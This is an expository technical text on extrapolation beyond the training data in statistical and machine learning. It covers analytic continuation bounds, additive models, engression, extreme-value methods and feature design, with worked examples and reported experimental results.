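A much stronger assumption is that the target is holomorphic, meaning that it still has a derivative when its inputs are complex numbers. Holomorphic functions are analytic, which excludes the ramp. Analytic continuation extends exact values on an interval to wherever the function remains holomorphic, but real data are never exact.

The Chebyshev polynomial $T_n$ shows what a small error can do. It stays between $-1$ and 1 on the interval $[-1, 1]$, but at a point $w > 1$ it equals

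$$T_n(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\zeta(w)^n + \zeta(w)^{-n}\big), \qquad \zeta(w) = w + \sqrt{w^2 - 1}.$$

At $w = 1.25$, $\zeta$ is $1.25 + 0.75 = 2$, so the polynomial's value roughly doubles each time the degree increases by one. Adding $0.001\,T_{20}$ to a target changes it by at most 0.001 on the training interval, but by about 524 at $w = 1.25$. *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) proves more generally that knowing a holomorphic function approximately in one region does not bound its value anywhere outside that region.

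A bound on the function's size restores some control. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, consider a function that is holomorphic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane. The ellipse has foci at $-1$ and 1, and its two semi-axes add up to $\rho$. If the samples on $[-1, 1]$ are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the best achievable error at $x$ is, up to constants and logarithms,

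$$\varepsilon^{\alpha(x)}, \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \frac{\log \zeta(x)}{\log \rho}.$$

For $\rho = 4$, the ellipse crosses the real line at 2.125. At $x = 1.25$, $\alpha$ is one half, so data accurate to six digits determine about three digits of the function's value. At $x = 2$, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and the data determine almost none. A least-squares polynomial fit achieves this rate if the degree is low enough, and Demanet and Townsend prove that no method, linear or nonlinear, can do asymptotically better.

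More precise data reduce the extrapolation error, but smaller input errors are amplified more. At 1.25, an input error of $10^{-6}$ grows a thousandfold, to $10^{-3}$, and one of $10^{-12}$ grows a millionfold, to $10^{-6}$. Trefethen calls such a problem well-posed but says it has an infinite condition number, because no constant limits the amplification. Even more accuracy is lost if the function is bounded only in a narrow strip around the real line. For a strip of half-width 1, three correct digits at a distance of $2\pi$ require data accurate to 45,000 digits.

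More samples do not remove errors that may all point in the worst direction. With $\rho = 4$, a function bounded by 1 and data accurate to six digits, about 400 equally spaced samples are enough, and more do not improve the guarantee. Averaging over more samples does reduce independent random noise.

A function that is smooth on the entire real line can also have a small ellipse. For example, $1/(1+x^2)$ becomes infinite at $i$ and $-i$, so its guarantee ends at $x = 1.41$. Training data give some indication of such limits, because the function's Chebyshev coefficients shrink roughly like $\rho^{-n}$. But noise hides the small coefficients, which may include the coefficient of a term like $0.001\,T_{20}$.

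### A training cube made 1.25 times as wide

Adcock and colleagues extend this theory to targets with many inputs, even infinitely many. They describe a target by numbers $b_i$, which are larger for inputs in which it is less smooth, and a smoothness budget, here called $\eta$. The target must be holomorphic, with size at most 1, in every product of ellipses whose parameters $\rho_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i\left(\frac{\rho_i + \rho_i^{-1}}{2} - 1\right) \le \eta.$$

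Training inputs come uniformly from a cube with coordinates between $-1$ and 1. The test distribution can be anything inside a cube with coordinates between $-w$ and $w$, including a distribution with no mass in the training cube. For some $p$ between 0 and 1, the theorem requires that the $b_i$ decay fast enough for $\sum_i b_i^p$ to be finite (in a slightly strengthened sense) and that

$$\big(\zeta(w)^{2/p - 1} - 1\big)\sum_i b_i < \eta.$$

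With $m$ noise-free examples, the largest error in the wider cube is then at most a constant times $(m/\log^4 m)^{1 - 1/p}$ with high probability.

Take a cube 1.25 times as wide, so that $\zeta = 2$, and let $p = 1/2$. The exponent $2/p - 1$ is 3, the factor is $2^3 = 8$, and the condition becomes $7\sum_i b_i < \eta$. The error then falls roughly as $1/m$. Other values of $p$ exchange smoothness for speed:

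| $p$ | Factor $2^{2/p-1}$ | Condition | Error, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 | $3\sum b_i < \eta$ | $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| 1/2 | 8 | $7\sum b_i < \eta$ | $1/m$ |
| 1/3 | 32 | $31\sum b_i < \eta$ | $1/m^2$ |

The condition in the middle row is demanding because it guarantees predictions up to 1.25 only if the target is holomorphic, in each input separately, in an ellipse that reaches past 8 on the real line. The logarithm also matters, since with a million examples $\log^4 m$ is about 36,000 and $m/\log^4 m$ is only 27.

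The bound behind this theorem is multiplicative, unlike the distance between distributions. Adcock and colleagues take any two models in a class and divide their largest difference in the test region by their root-mean-square difference in training. If the largest such ratio is finite, shrinking the training error also shrinks the error in the test region. For suitable polynomials with $k$ terms, the ratio is at most $\sqrt{k}$.

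Adcock and colleagues call one consequence a "blessing of high dimensionality". With a single input, the error of a polynomial approximation to a holomorphic function falls exponentially with the number of terms inside the training interval, but only as a power of that number when extrapolating stably outside it. With very many inputs, the error inside the training cube already falls only as a power of $m$, and it falls at the same rate in a moderately wider cube. The gap between the two rates disappears partly because predictions inside the cube improve more slowly. If later inputs matter less and less, the test region can also extend further and further in them.

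### Which networks the theorem covers

The same guarantee holds for a specially built class of networks with tanh activations. Their hidden weights can take only certain values, chosen so that the networks imitate polynomials, and only the last layer can be trained freely. The construction also depends on $w$, so the modeller needs to know roughly how far the test inputs will reach.

An ordinary class of ReLU networks has no such guarantee. It includes pairs of networks that are identical on the training cube but differ by a ramp outside it, so the worst-case ratio is infinite. Any successful extrapolation then depends on which network training produces.

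Adcock and colleagues did have some success with ordinary networks. They trained 15-layer tanh networks on formulas for an electrical circuit and a piston, which have six and seven inputs respectively. For the circuit, with $m$ training points, the error fell as $m^{-0.4}$ inside the training cube and as $m^{-0.19}$ in a cube 1.3 times as wide, where about 79% of test points lay outside the training cube. Halving the error took about 6 times as much data inside the training cube and 38 times as much in the wider one. Since tanh networks level off far from the data, there is little reason to expect similar results in much wider cubes.

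The theory also underestimates how far polynomials can extrapolate. On a test function with 32 inputs, it predicted no convergence for cubes at least 1.343 times as wide, yet the error of an adaptive polynomial fit kept falling for cubes 1.6 and 1.8 times as wide. At 1.25 times, the predicted rate is only about $m^{-0.08}$, so a hundred times as much data would reduce the guaranteed error by about a third. The theory's condition for convergence is sufficient but probably not necessary, at least for particular functions.

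Label noise restricts the theorem more. The theorem's noise term is the square root of the sum of the squared label errors, divided by about $\log^2 m$, so it grows with $m$ if the label errors are all of similar size. The theorem therefore suits precise computer simulations better than noisy measurements.

### Extreme inputs

In climate and insurance records, the training region has no fixed edge, because the largest observation keeps growing as data accumulate. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* reviews methods for this situation. They rely on a theorem that, for most common distributions, values above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

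$$P(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\gamma$ can be estimated from the largest observations alone.

Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, extrapolate a regression by transforming the input and the response so that both follow the same Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. Under fairly general conditions, the median of the transformed response is then close to a straight line for large inputs. They fit that line and transform the result back to the original scale. The approach covers many models that add noise to the response, and also those that add it to the input, as the method engression assumes.

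Suppose that $X$ already follows a Laplace distribution and $Y = X^2$. For large $X$, the transformed response is exactly $X - \log 2$, so the parabola becomes a line. Transforming back requires the tail of $Y$. With a threshold at $X = 3$, which 2.5% of inputs exceed, and the theoretical shape $\gamma = 0$, the Pareto formula gives $9 + 6 \times 3 = 27$ at $X = 6$. This is the familiar straight-line continuation, and it is 25% below the true value of 36.

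A higher threshold reduces the relative error. Three units past the threshold, the error is 25% for a threshold of 3, 11% for 6 and 6% for 9. This agrees with Buriticá and Engelke's guarantee that the relative error vanishes as the threshold rises. But raising the threshold by three units requires about 20 times as much data, because the tail of the Laplace distribution shrinks by that factor.

When several inputs are heavy-tailed, another approach uses only their direction. If the label's distribution stabilises as the inputs grow, a classifier for very large inputs can ignore their size and learn from the largest training examples. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) applies this idea to quantile prediction. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect in a network, but it does not ensure that the label's distribution stabilises.

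These methods treat extreme test points as rare draws from the training distribution, so they do not allow for a change in the relation between input and response. For example, flood damage may rise steadily with river flow, then jump when the water overtops a levee. A modeller who checks the tail formula against the largest floods so far will not find the jump if none of them overtopped the levee.

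### Predicting an unseen phase

Physical phase transitions look like the kind of change that smoothness cannot predict, but sometimes the abruptness is only in a derived quantity. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, give the example of a magnet whose free energy at temperature $T$ and magnetisation $m$ is, apart from a constant,

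$$f(T, m) = \left(1 - \frac{T_c}{T}\right)\frac{m^2}{2} + \left(\frac{T_c}{T}\right)^3 \frac{m^4}{12}.$$

The magnet settles where $f$ is lowest. Above the critical temperature $T_c = 1.5$, the minimum is at $m = 0$. Below it, the coefficient of $m^2$ is negative and there are two minima, at $m = \pm 0.62$ when $T = 1.2$. The surface is smooth at $T_c$, so a method that extends it accurately also predicts the new phase.

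Wei and colleagues trained models on temperatures between 2 and 3 and tested them between 1 and 2. They ran similar tests on four other systems, one of which used laboratory measurements of a superconductor. They compared polynomials, Gaussian processes (a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions) and standard neural networks. The table gives the average error in the test region as a percentage of the true values' standard deviation.

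| System | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Superconductor | 11.9% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Electron coupled to crystal vibrations | 3.5% | 2.3% | 39.5% |
| Mixture of two substances | 2.4% | 0.0% | 36.5% |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The tanh network did best on the fluid because its predictions levelled off to a nearly constant temperature profile outside the training range, which was almost right. Training covered strong heating, where the fluid circulates. Below the transition, the fluid is still and its temperature profile no longer depends on the heating. However, the network placed the transition less accurately than the polynomial did, with an error of 10.8% against 5.0%.

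Building physics into the networks did not solve the problem. For the magnet, Wei and colleagues fixed the formula's dependence on $m$ and let a small network learn how the coefficients vary with temperature. The true coefficient of $m^2$ falls from 0.25 at $T = 3$ to 0.125 at $T = 2$ and reaches zero at $T = 1.5$. The learned coefficient never crossed zero, so the second phase did not appear. The tangent to the true curve at $T = 2$ crosses zero at $T = 1.33$, so the learned curve evidently flattened out.

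The comparison somewhat favours the polynomials because Wei and colleagues fixed their degree on physical grounds for three of the systems. For the electron they chose degree four because it is the lowest even degree that lets the minimum move away from zero, as it does in the unseen phase. The experiment therefore shows what a well-chosen class of functions can do, but not that training data alone would have led to that class.

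Their error bound applies to models that are weighted sums of fixed features $\phi(x)$. Let $A$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the test region and $B$ its average over the training region. If the model's error is a weighted sum of the features, its mean square over the test region is at most $\lambda$ times its mean square over the training region, where $\lambda$ is the largest number satisfying $Av = \lambda Bv$ for some nonzero vector $v$. Computing $\lambda$ requires no labels. For training on $[-1, 1]$ and testing on $[1, 3]$, $\lambda$ is about 14 if the error is a straight line and 254 if it is a quadratic.

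The observed ratio stayed below this bound for all five systems and every training size, while older bounds were many orders of magnitude looser. The bound grew roughly as a power of the distance between the training region and the transition. Simpler estimates of the error were too low. For the magnet, the Gaussian process underestimated its squared error about tenfold, and estimates from twenty labelled points in the unseen phase were usually less than half the true error.

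The bound assumes that the error belongs to the chosen class, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only approximately for four of the systems. They count the magnet as exact, but its formula contains powers of $1/T$, which are not polynomials in $T$. All five transitions are continuous. At a discontinuous transition, such as the boiling of water, the measured quantity can jump, and a smooth surface fitted on one side would miss the jump even if it matched the training data well.

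## Additive structure and input noise as ways past the data

Smoothness limits how much a function can change a short distance past the edge of the data. It gives little help with a camel on grass, where each feature is familiar but the pair is new. A modeller can fill such a gap by assuming that each feature makes its own separate contribution to the answer. The target is then additive, $f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y)$. If $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, three values determine the fourth:

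$$f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) - f(0,0).$$

This extrapolation fails if the target contains even one interaction term. Adding $cxy$ to the target changes its value at (1,1) by $c$ but leaves its values at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) unchanged, because the product is zero there. Data from those three cells are therefore compatible with every value of $c$.

Additivity also depends on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose a tumour's size is 100 without treatment, 50 with drug A and 40 with drug B. Adding the two effects gives a size of $-10$ with both drugs, while multiplying them gives 20. Both rules fit the three measurements exactly, and taking logarithms turns the multiplicative rule into an additive one. The modeller therefore has to choose a scale as well. In this case, the modeller knows from outside the data that a negative size is impossible.

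### How much of a table the data must cover

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, work out which training distributions are enough to determine an additive target function. For two features with finitely many values, each value can be drawn as a point, with a line between two points if the training data contain that pair. If the lines connect all the points, the data determine the function for every pair. With 10 animals and 10 backgrounds, 19 well-chosen pairs out of the 100 are enough.

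The camel table fails this test because its two lines join camels to sand and cows to grass, and nothing connects the two pairs. Raising the contribution of "camel" by any amount and lowering that of "sand" by the same amount leaves predictions on the training data unchanged but changes the prediction for a camel on grass. Pictures of cows on sand would connect the table. If the target is 1 for camels and 0 for cows, its value for a camel on grass is then $1 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

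Real models have some training error, so Dong and Ma also ask how much it can grow. Like Adcock and colleagues, they take the worst case over pairs of models in a class, but they measure the difference by its mean square in both training and testing:

$$\tau = \sup_{u} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\, u(x)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\, u(x)^2},$$

where $P$ is the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution, and $u$ the difference between two models in the class.

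If the true function $g$ belongs to the class, the test error of a model $f$ is at most $\tau$ times its training error. For additive functions on a table, they prove that

$$\tau \le \frac{2}{\lambda_2} \max \frac{Q(x_i = t)}{P(x_i = t)},$$

where the maximum runs over both features and all their values. The number $\lambda_2$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from the table's probabilities. It is zero when the table falls into unconnected parts and small when only rare examples connect them.

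Suppose the three filled cells of the camel table are equally common and every test picture shows a camel on grass. Then $\lambda_2$ is 0.5 and the largest ratio is 3, because a third of the training pictures show camels and all the test pictures do. The bound is 12, while the true worst case is 9, which occurs when equal-sized errors in the three cells all shift the fourth prediction in the same direction. If cows on sand make up 1% of the training pictures and the other two cells share the rest equally, the worst case rises to about 104.

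### Correlated features

The same idea works for numerical features. Dong and Ma give the example of a model trained on weather records from the west coast of the United States and used to predict lightning storms on the east coast. Rain and low temperatures coincide much less in the east than in the west, although each variable has a similar range on both coasts.

Their theorem covers sums $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, where each $f_i$ can be any function with finite mean square. It assumes that each feature has the same distribution in training and testing, and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. Then

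$$\tau \le \frac{d}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the training features' correlation matrix. For two features with correlation 0.9, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1 and the bound is 20. This is close to the best possible. If the correlation changes to $-0.9$ in testing, an error proportional to the difference between the standardised features grows 19-fold. At a correlation of 0.99, the bound is 200.

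A related theorem divides the features into two groups and allows any interaction within a group but none between groups. To allow interactions within a group, it requires the joint distribution of each whole group to stay the same.

(With Gaussian features, no combination is strictly outside the support, but some can be arbitrarily more common in testing than in training, so a bound based on that ratio gives no guarantee.)

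A general neural network has no comparable guarantee. Dong and Ma prove that, except in degenerate cases, when the test distribution extends beyond the training support, some pairs of two-layer networks agree perfectly in training but differ greatly in testing. In the two-by-two table, the ReLU unit $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ outputs 0 in the three training cells and 1 at (1,1), so adding any multiple of it to a network changes the prediction at (1,1) without affecting the training loss. Restricting the model to a sum of one network per feature prevents this. In Dong and Ma's experiments on artificial data, models with this structure extrapolated better than unstructured ones.

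### Testing for interactions

Training data can refute additivity only if they cover more cells than it takes to determine an additive function. In a connected ten-by-ten table, an additive function can fit 19 filled cells whatever their values, so those cells can't test additivity. The same is true of three filled cells in the camel table. With 60 cells of the ten-by-ten table filled, there are 41 independent checks, each comparing a cell with the value that the others imply. Passing them all makes additivity more plausible, but an interaction confined to a missing cell would still go unnoticed.

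Small departures from additivity can also matter a lot. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the best additive model, averaged over the training and test distributions. Dong and Ma bound the test error by $(8\tau + 4)\varepsilon$ plus $4\tau$ times the training error. At $\tau = 20$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 contributes 1.64 to the bound. $\varepsilon$ cannot be computed from the training data alone, because half of the average is over the test distribution.

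### New combinations of hidden factors

Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Image data does not list the factors behind each image separately, so generalising in this way requires a model of how hidden factors produce the image. An additive decoder is a network that turns each factor, or group of factors, into a partial image and adds the partial images together. In a scene with a ball and a block on a black background, each pixel is the sum of the ball's contribution and the block's. If each object has two possible positions, pictures of three of the four combinations determine every pixel of the fourth. The sum is wrong where the objects overlap, because the nearer one hides the other.

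The additive form can also help a learner find the true factors. Suppose these are the horizontal positions of the ball and the block, but the learner uses their sum and difference instead. Changing the sum or the difference moves both objects, and the image is no longer a sum of one part per variable, unless every pixel depends on the positions in a particular quadratic way. Requiring additivity therefore rules out most such mixtures if the true process is additive.

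Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, prove a more general result about probability distributions. In their models, an attribute, such as the set of drugs applied to a cell, determines the distribution of hidden concepts $c$, and the concepts generate the observed features. For each attribute $a$, they consider its log-density ratio to a reference attribute $a_0$:

$$\Delta_a(c) = \log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0).$$

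If two drugs do not interact on this scale, their ratios add up, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, suppose a concept is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 0 without drugs, 1 with drug A and 2 with drug B. With both drugs, it is still normal with variance 1, and its mean is 3.

Some interactions are allowed if the data include them. Ten drugs have 1,024 possible combinations. If only single drugs and pairs have effects of their own on the log scale, the 56 conditions with at most two drugs determine the distribution of features under all the others. The proof assumes that every concept value is possible under every attribute and that the features preserve the information in the concept distributions. Two models can represent the hidden concepts differently and still make the same predictions for new combinations. Yi and colleagues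 note that, without an assumption linking the attributes, a model can be changed arbitrarily under a new attribute while behaving the same under every observed one.

Their data are labelled by attribute, so each condition is a separate environment and the result goes beyond the single-environment setting. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also relaxes that setting, by allowing the learner one test example from outside the training support. It gives conditions, including a form of minimal change between environments, under which the learner can use that example to identify hidden factors.

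### Noise before and after the nonlinearity

Additivity needs every value of each feature to occur somewhere in training, so it cannot extend $x^2$ to $x = 6$. Noise sometimes can move the edge outward, if it enters in the right place. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, contrast two models:

$$Y = g(X) + \eta \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = g(X + \eta).$$

In the usual model (left), the noise $\eta$ shifts the outcome, whereas in the pre-additive model (right) it shifts the input before $g$ acts. An oven fits the pre-additive model if its true temperature differs randomly from the dial setting $X$ and the browning of the bread depends on the true temperature.

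Suppose $X$ is at most 2, the noise is uniform between $-1$ and 1, and $g$ is increasing. When $X = 2$, the pre-additive model evaluates $g$ at points between 1 and 3, so the largest outcomes come close to $g(3)$. The table shows the outcomes for $X$ between 1 and 2 with $g(x) = x^2$, which is increasing over the relevant range.

| $X$ | Noise inside $g$: median | 75th percentile | Maximum | Noise outside $g$: median | 75th percentile | Maximum |
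|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

A learner doesn't have to know the noise distribution in advance. With the noise inside $g$, the 75th percentile at $X = 1.5$ is 4, the same as the median at $X = 2$, so the 75th percentile of the noise must be 0.5. The 75th percentile at $X = 2$ is 6.25, which must then be $g(2.5)$, although no training input exceeds 2. In the same way, the maximum at $X = 1$ matches the median at $X = 2$, so the largest noise value is 1, and the maximum at $X = 2$ gives $g(3) = 9$. With the noise outside $g$, the spread is the same at every input and contains no information about $g(3)$.

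This argument holds only if $g$ is monotone, because otherwise the percentiles of the noise would not correspond to those of the outcome. If $g$ rose and then fell, the same outcome could come from a large or a small noise value.

### Training on the whole distribution

A network trained with squared error learns only the average outcome at each input and ignores the spread. Engression trains a network $g(x, \varepsilon)$ that takes a random number $\varepsilon$ along with the input, so that repeated draws produce a distribution of outcomes. It minimises

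$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y - g(X, \varepsilon)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|g(X, \varepsilon) - g(X, \varepsilon')|\,\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent draws. The first term rewards outcomes close to the observed one, and the second rewards variety. If $Y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a model that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.5. One that outputs 0 and 1 equally often has a loss of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$. In general, only the true distribution attains the minimum.

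For extrapolation, Shen and Meinshausen use the form $Y = g(X + \eta) + \beta X$. Their main theorem assumes that the true process has this form with a nonlinear $g$, that every candidate $g$ is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, and that the noise is symmetric and never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$ in size. The training inputs cover everything up to $x_{\max}$. With unlimited data, engression then recovers the noise distribution, $\beta$, and $g$ up to

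$$x_{\max} + \eta_{\max}.$$

In the example, this limit is 3. Monotonicity is needed only within $\eta_{\max}$ of the edge on either side. Fitting a single percentile would not be enough, even in a model with the noise inside $g$.

How far the predictions extend depends on the quantity being predicted. The median is correct up to $X = 3$, the 75th percentile only up to 2.5, where it already depends on $g(3)$, and the 10th percentile up to 3.8. The average depends on the whole noise range, so past the edge of the training data it involves values of $g$ that the data do not determine.

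If the noise is unbounded, $g$ can in theory be determined on the whole number line, but a finite sample contains few of the large noise values needed to estimate it far from the data. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, learning about $g(5)$ from examples at $X = 2$ requires a noise value of at least 3, which occurs about once in 740 examples.

As an extreme case, suppose $g$ is a quadratic and the training inputs take only two values. Infinitely many quadratics pass through the two average outcomes, so ordinary regression cannot choose among them. With the noise inside $g$, the difference in the spread of outcomes at the two inputs indicates how much steeper $g$ is at one than at the other, which supplies the missing information. Shen and Meinshausen prove that in this case the error in the coefficients shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$, so eight times as much data halves their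 bound on the error.

If the noise is actually outside $g$, engression infers a constant slope from the constant spread. For $Y = X^2 + X + \eta$ with inputs 1 and 2, it converges to the straight line $4X - 2$. At $X = 3$, this line gives 10 instead of the correct 12, a moderate error compared with the arbitrary predictions that regression permits.

### Simulated and real data

Shen and Meinshausen simulated four functions with normal noise inside $g$ and training inputs up to 2. Engression and ordinary regression used the same network architecture, and each ran 20 times. All the methods fitted the training region almost perfectly. Beyond it, the regression networks' predictions varied widely between runs. Engression's medians stayed close together and near the truth up to about $X = 4$, two standard deviations of the noise past the edge of the training region. In the two settings where the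 researchers varied the noise, more noise extended the accurate range.

They then took 30 pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health, and predicted each variable from the other where possible. They cut the data at one of five points along the input and trained on one side. This gave 590 tests, all outside the training range. They chose the network settings by cross-validation. The table shows how often each method's squared error exceeded the best method's by more than a given margin.

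| Margin | Engression | Network, absolute error | Network, squared error | Linear regression | Quantile forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 44% | 56% | 54% | 83% |
| 30% | 12% | 22% | 41% | 34% | 62% |
| 100% | 3% | 9% | 25% | 11% | 28% |

Engression did best at every margin, but this is limited evidence for pre-additive noise. If $Y = g(X + \eta)$, then $X = g^{-1}(Y) - \eta$, with the noise outside the function. The assumption therefore fails in at least one direction for every nonlinear pair, and Shen and Meinshausen tested nearly all the pairs in both directions. They see engression's success as a sign of robustness. Engression may also have done well partly because it tends towards a straight line, since linear regression beat the squared-error networks too.

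We can test the pre-additive assumption on the training data. Without the linear term, all percentile curves must be the same curve shifted horizontally. In the table of percentiles, the 75th percentile at $X = 2$ and the maximum at $X = 1.5$ both estimate $g(2.5)$, so a clear disagreement between them would refute the model. If the curves are shifted vertically instead, the noise is outside $g$.

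Even perfect agreement doesn't test the assumption that raising $X$ past the edge of the training data has the same effect as the noise did. For example, an oven might switch on a second heating element whenever its dial passes 2. Random variation at a setting of 2 would never trigger it, so the training distribution would be the same as for an oven without the second element.

### Interactions from one factor at a time

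*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* combines additive effects with noise inside the interaction terms. Its method, DExtrI, trains on data in which at most one input differs from zero, and predicts outcomes when several do. The model is

$$Y = \sum_j f_j(X_j) + \sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k \cdot X + h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where the $f_j$ are separate effects, each $g_k$ is an interaction that depends on a weighted sum of at least two inputs, and the functions $h_k$ turn one random number $\varepsilon$ into the noise for each interaction.

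Suppose the outcome is $Y = e^{X_1 + X_2 + \eta}$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the doses of two drugs and $\eta$ is noise. With $\eta = 0$, the outcome is 1 without drugs and 2.72 with one unit of either drug. For one unit of each, an additive model would predict 4.44, but the correct value is 7.39. If each drug's effect were added separately, it would shift all outcomes equally and leave their spread unchanged. Instead, one unit of either drug multiplies the spread by 2.72, so the doses must act inside the same nonlinear function as the noise.

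The theorem shows that data from single inputs identify the model, and hence every combination of inputs within the observed ranges. Its conditions are demanding. The noise must be unbounded, the interaction part must increase with $\varepsilon$, and each $g_k$ must be built from exponentials and polynomials but not be a polynomial itself. Different noise functions must also grow at different rates. The researchers' neural networks do not enforce all of these conditions.

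The conditions also exclude alternative models that no amount of single-drug data could rule out. One example is $Y = (e^{X_1} + e^{X_2} - 1)\,e^{\eta}$. When either dose is zero, this formula gives exactly the same distribution as the previous one. With one unit of each drug and $\eta = 0$, however, it gives 4.44 instead of 7.39. Choosing between them requires either measuring the effect of both drugs together or knowing how they act.

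The results on drug data were mixed. In a screen of 38 cancer drugs, the researchers trained on 11,856 measurements of single drugs and tested on 358,560 of pairs. DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.48 for engression, 1.68 for an additive network and 2.52 for a standard network. These errors are in units of the variance of the training outcomes, so even the best predictions were rough. In a larger screen of 101 drugs, the additive network did best, with an error of 0.73 against 0.82 for DExtrI. DExtrI was also tested on predicting how well a network would perform when five training settings changed together, after only 39 trials that changed one setting at a time. It had the lowest error on seven of these eight tasks.

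## Choosing features and architecture to fit the task

Additivity and pre-additive noise are assumptions about the target. A modeller can also build assumptions into a network's inputs or the operations it performs on them.

### Coordinates that bring test inputs back into range

Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of tanh units on $\sin x$ between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, then tested it between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. With $x$ itself as the input, the average error in the test range was 155.9% of the function's average size, worse than the 100% error from always predicting zero. With the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as the input, the same architecture had an error of 0.3% in the test range. Both versions had an error of 0.3% in the training range.

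The pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ is a point on a circle, and $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ give the same point. For example, the test input 7 gives the same pair as $7 - 2\pi$, or about 0.72, which lies in the training range. Every test input shares its pair with an input in the training range, so the network only has to interpolate.

These features assume that the target repeats every $2\pi$. The sine's ninth-degree Taylor polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine on the training range but does not repeat. Measured against this polynomial, the network's output is off by 99.8% in the test range. The labels had no noise, so the training data were in principle enough to distinguish the two curves. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the assumption and does not test Proposition 1, which concerns noisy labels.

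The choice of inputs had a similar effect on two pretrained models with fixed parameters. The error of TabPFN, which predicts labels for new rows of a table from the labelled rows, fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when it received the sine and cosine columns. The error of TimesFM, a time-series forecaster, fell from 8.9% to 1.0%. TimesFM did fairly well even without these columns, presumably because many series in its training data were periodic. When the series came from the Taylor polynomial instead, TimesFM still continued it as a wave, and its forecast was 9.5% off the sine and 99.8% off the polynomial.

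### Features that straighten the target

Other changes of coordinates leave the test inputs outside the training range but turn the target into a straight line. The functions $x^2$ and $4^{x-1}$ are both 1 at $x = 1$ and 4 at $x = 2$, and they stay close in between, but at $x = 10$ they are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of the input and output turns the power law into a line, $\log y = 2\log x$, and taking the logarithm of the output alone does the same for the exponential.

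Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy data with $x$ between 1 and 2 and tested them up to $x = 10$. On the power law, linear regression with both logarithms had an error of 3.2%. A neural network with the same two logarithms had an error of 83.3%, barely better than the 85.1% of a network without them. The network still had to extrapolate, because the logarithm of $x$ runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and reaches 2.30 in testing, and nothing in its architecture constrained it to a straight line.

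The features determined the continuation more than the data did. When the data came from the exponential, linear regression with both logarithms still predicted values close to the power law, 5.6% off $x^2$ and 99.8% off the exponential.

In another test, where the target was $\sin x \cos 2x$ and the features were the sines and cosines of $x$ and $2x$, the more flexible model did better. Linear regression had an error of about 82%, and a neural network had an error of 2.5%. The target equals $(\sin 3x - \sin x)/2$, and no weighted sum of the features gives $\sin 3x$, but a network can compute it from them. The network stayed accurate on the test inputs because these features, unlike logarithms, take the same values there as on training inputs. A flexible model therefore suits features that bring the test inputs back into the training range, but if the features only make the target linear,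 the model must extrapolate linearly.

### Chemistry, exoplanets, genes and tissue

The same pattern appeared in two scientific problems with known formulas. The first was a simulated chemical reaction, in which the concentration $x_1$ changes at the rate $F - Bx_1 - Rx_1x_2$. Aguilar and colleagues trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 and tested on concentrations between 0 and 2. With $x_1$ and the product $x_1x_2$ as features, linear regression recovered the three constants and had no error. A network had an error of 16.9% with these features and 24.4% without them.

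The other problem used Kepler's third law, by which a planet's orbital period is proportional to $a^{3/2}M^{-1/2}$, where $a$ is its distance from its star and $M$ is the star's mass. The training data were 1,881 exoplanets orbiting at less than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the test data were 481 more distant ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8% and estimated the exponents as 1.493 and $-0.493$. A network had an error of 60.9% with the logarithms and 79.0% without them. However, astronomers usually use this law to calculate an exoplanet's distance from its period and its star's mass, so many of these data obey it by construction.

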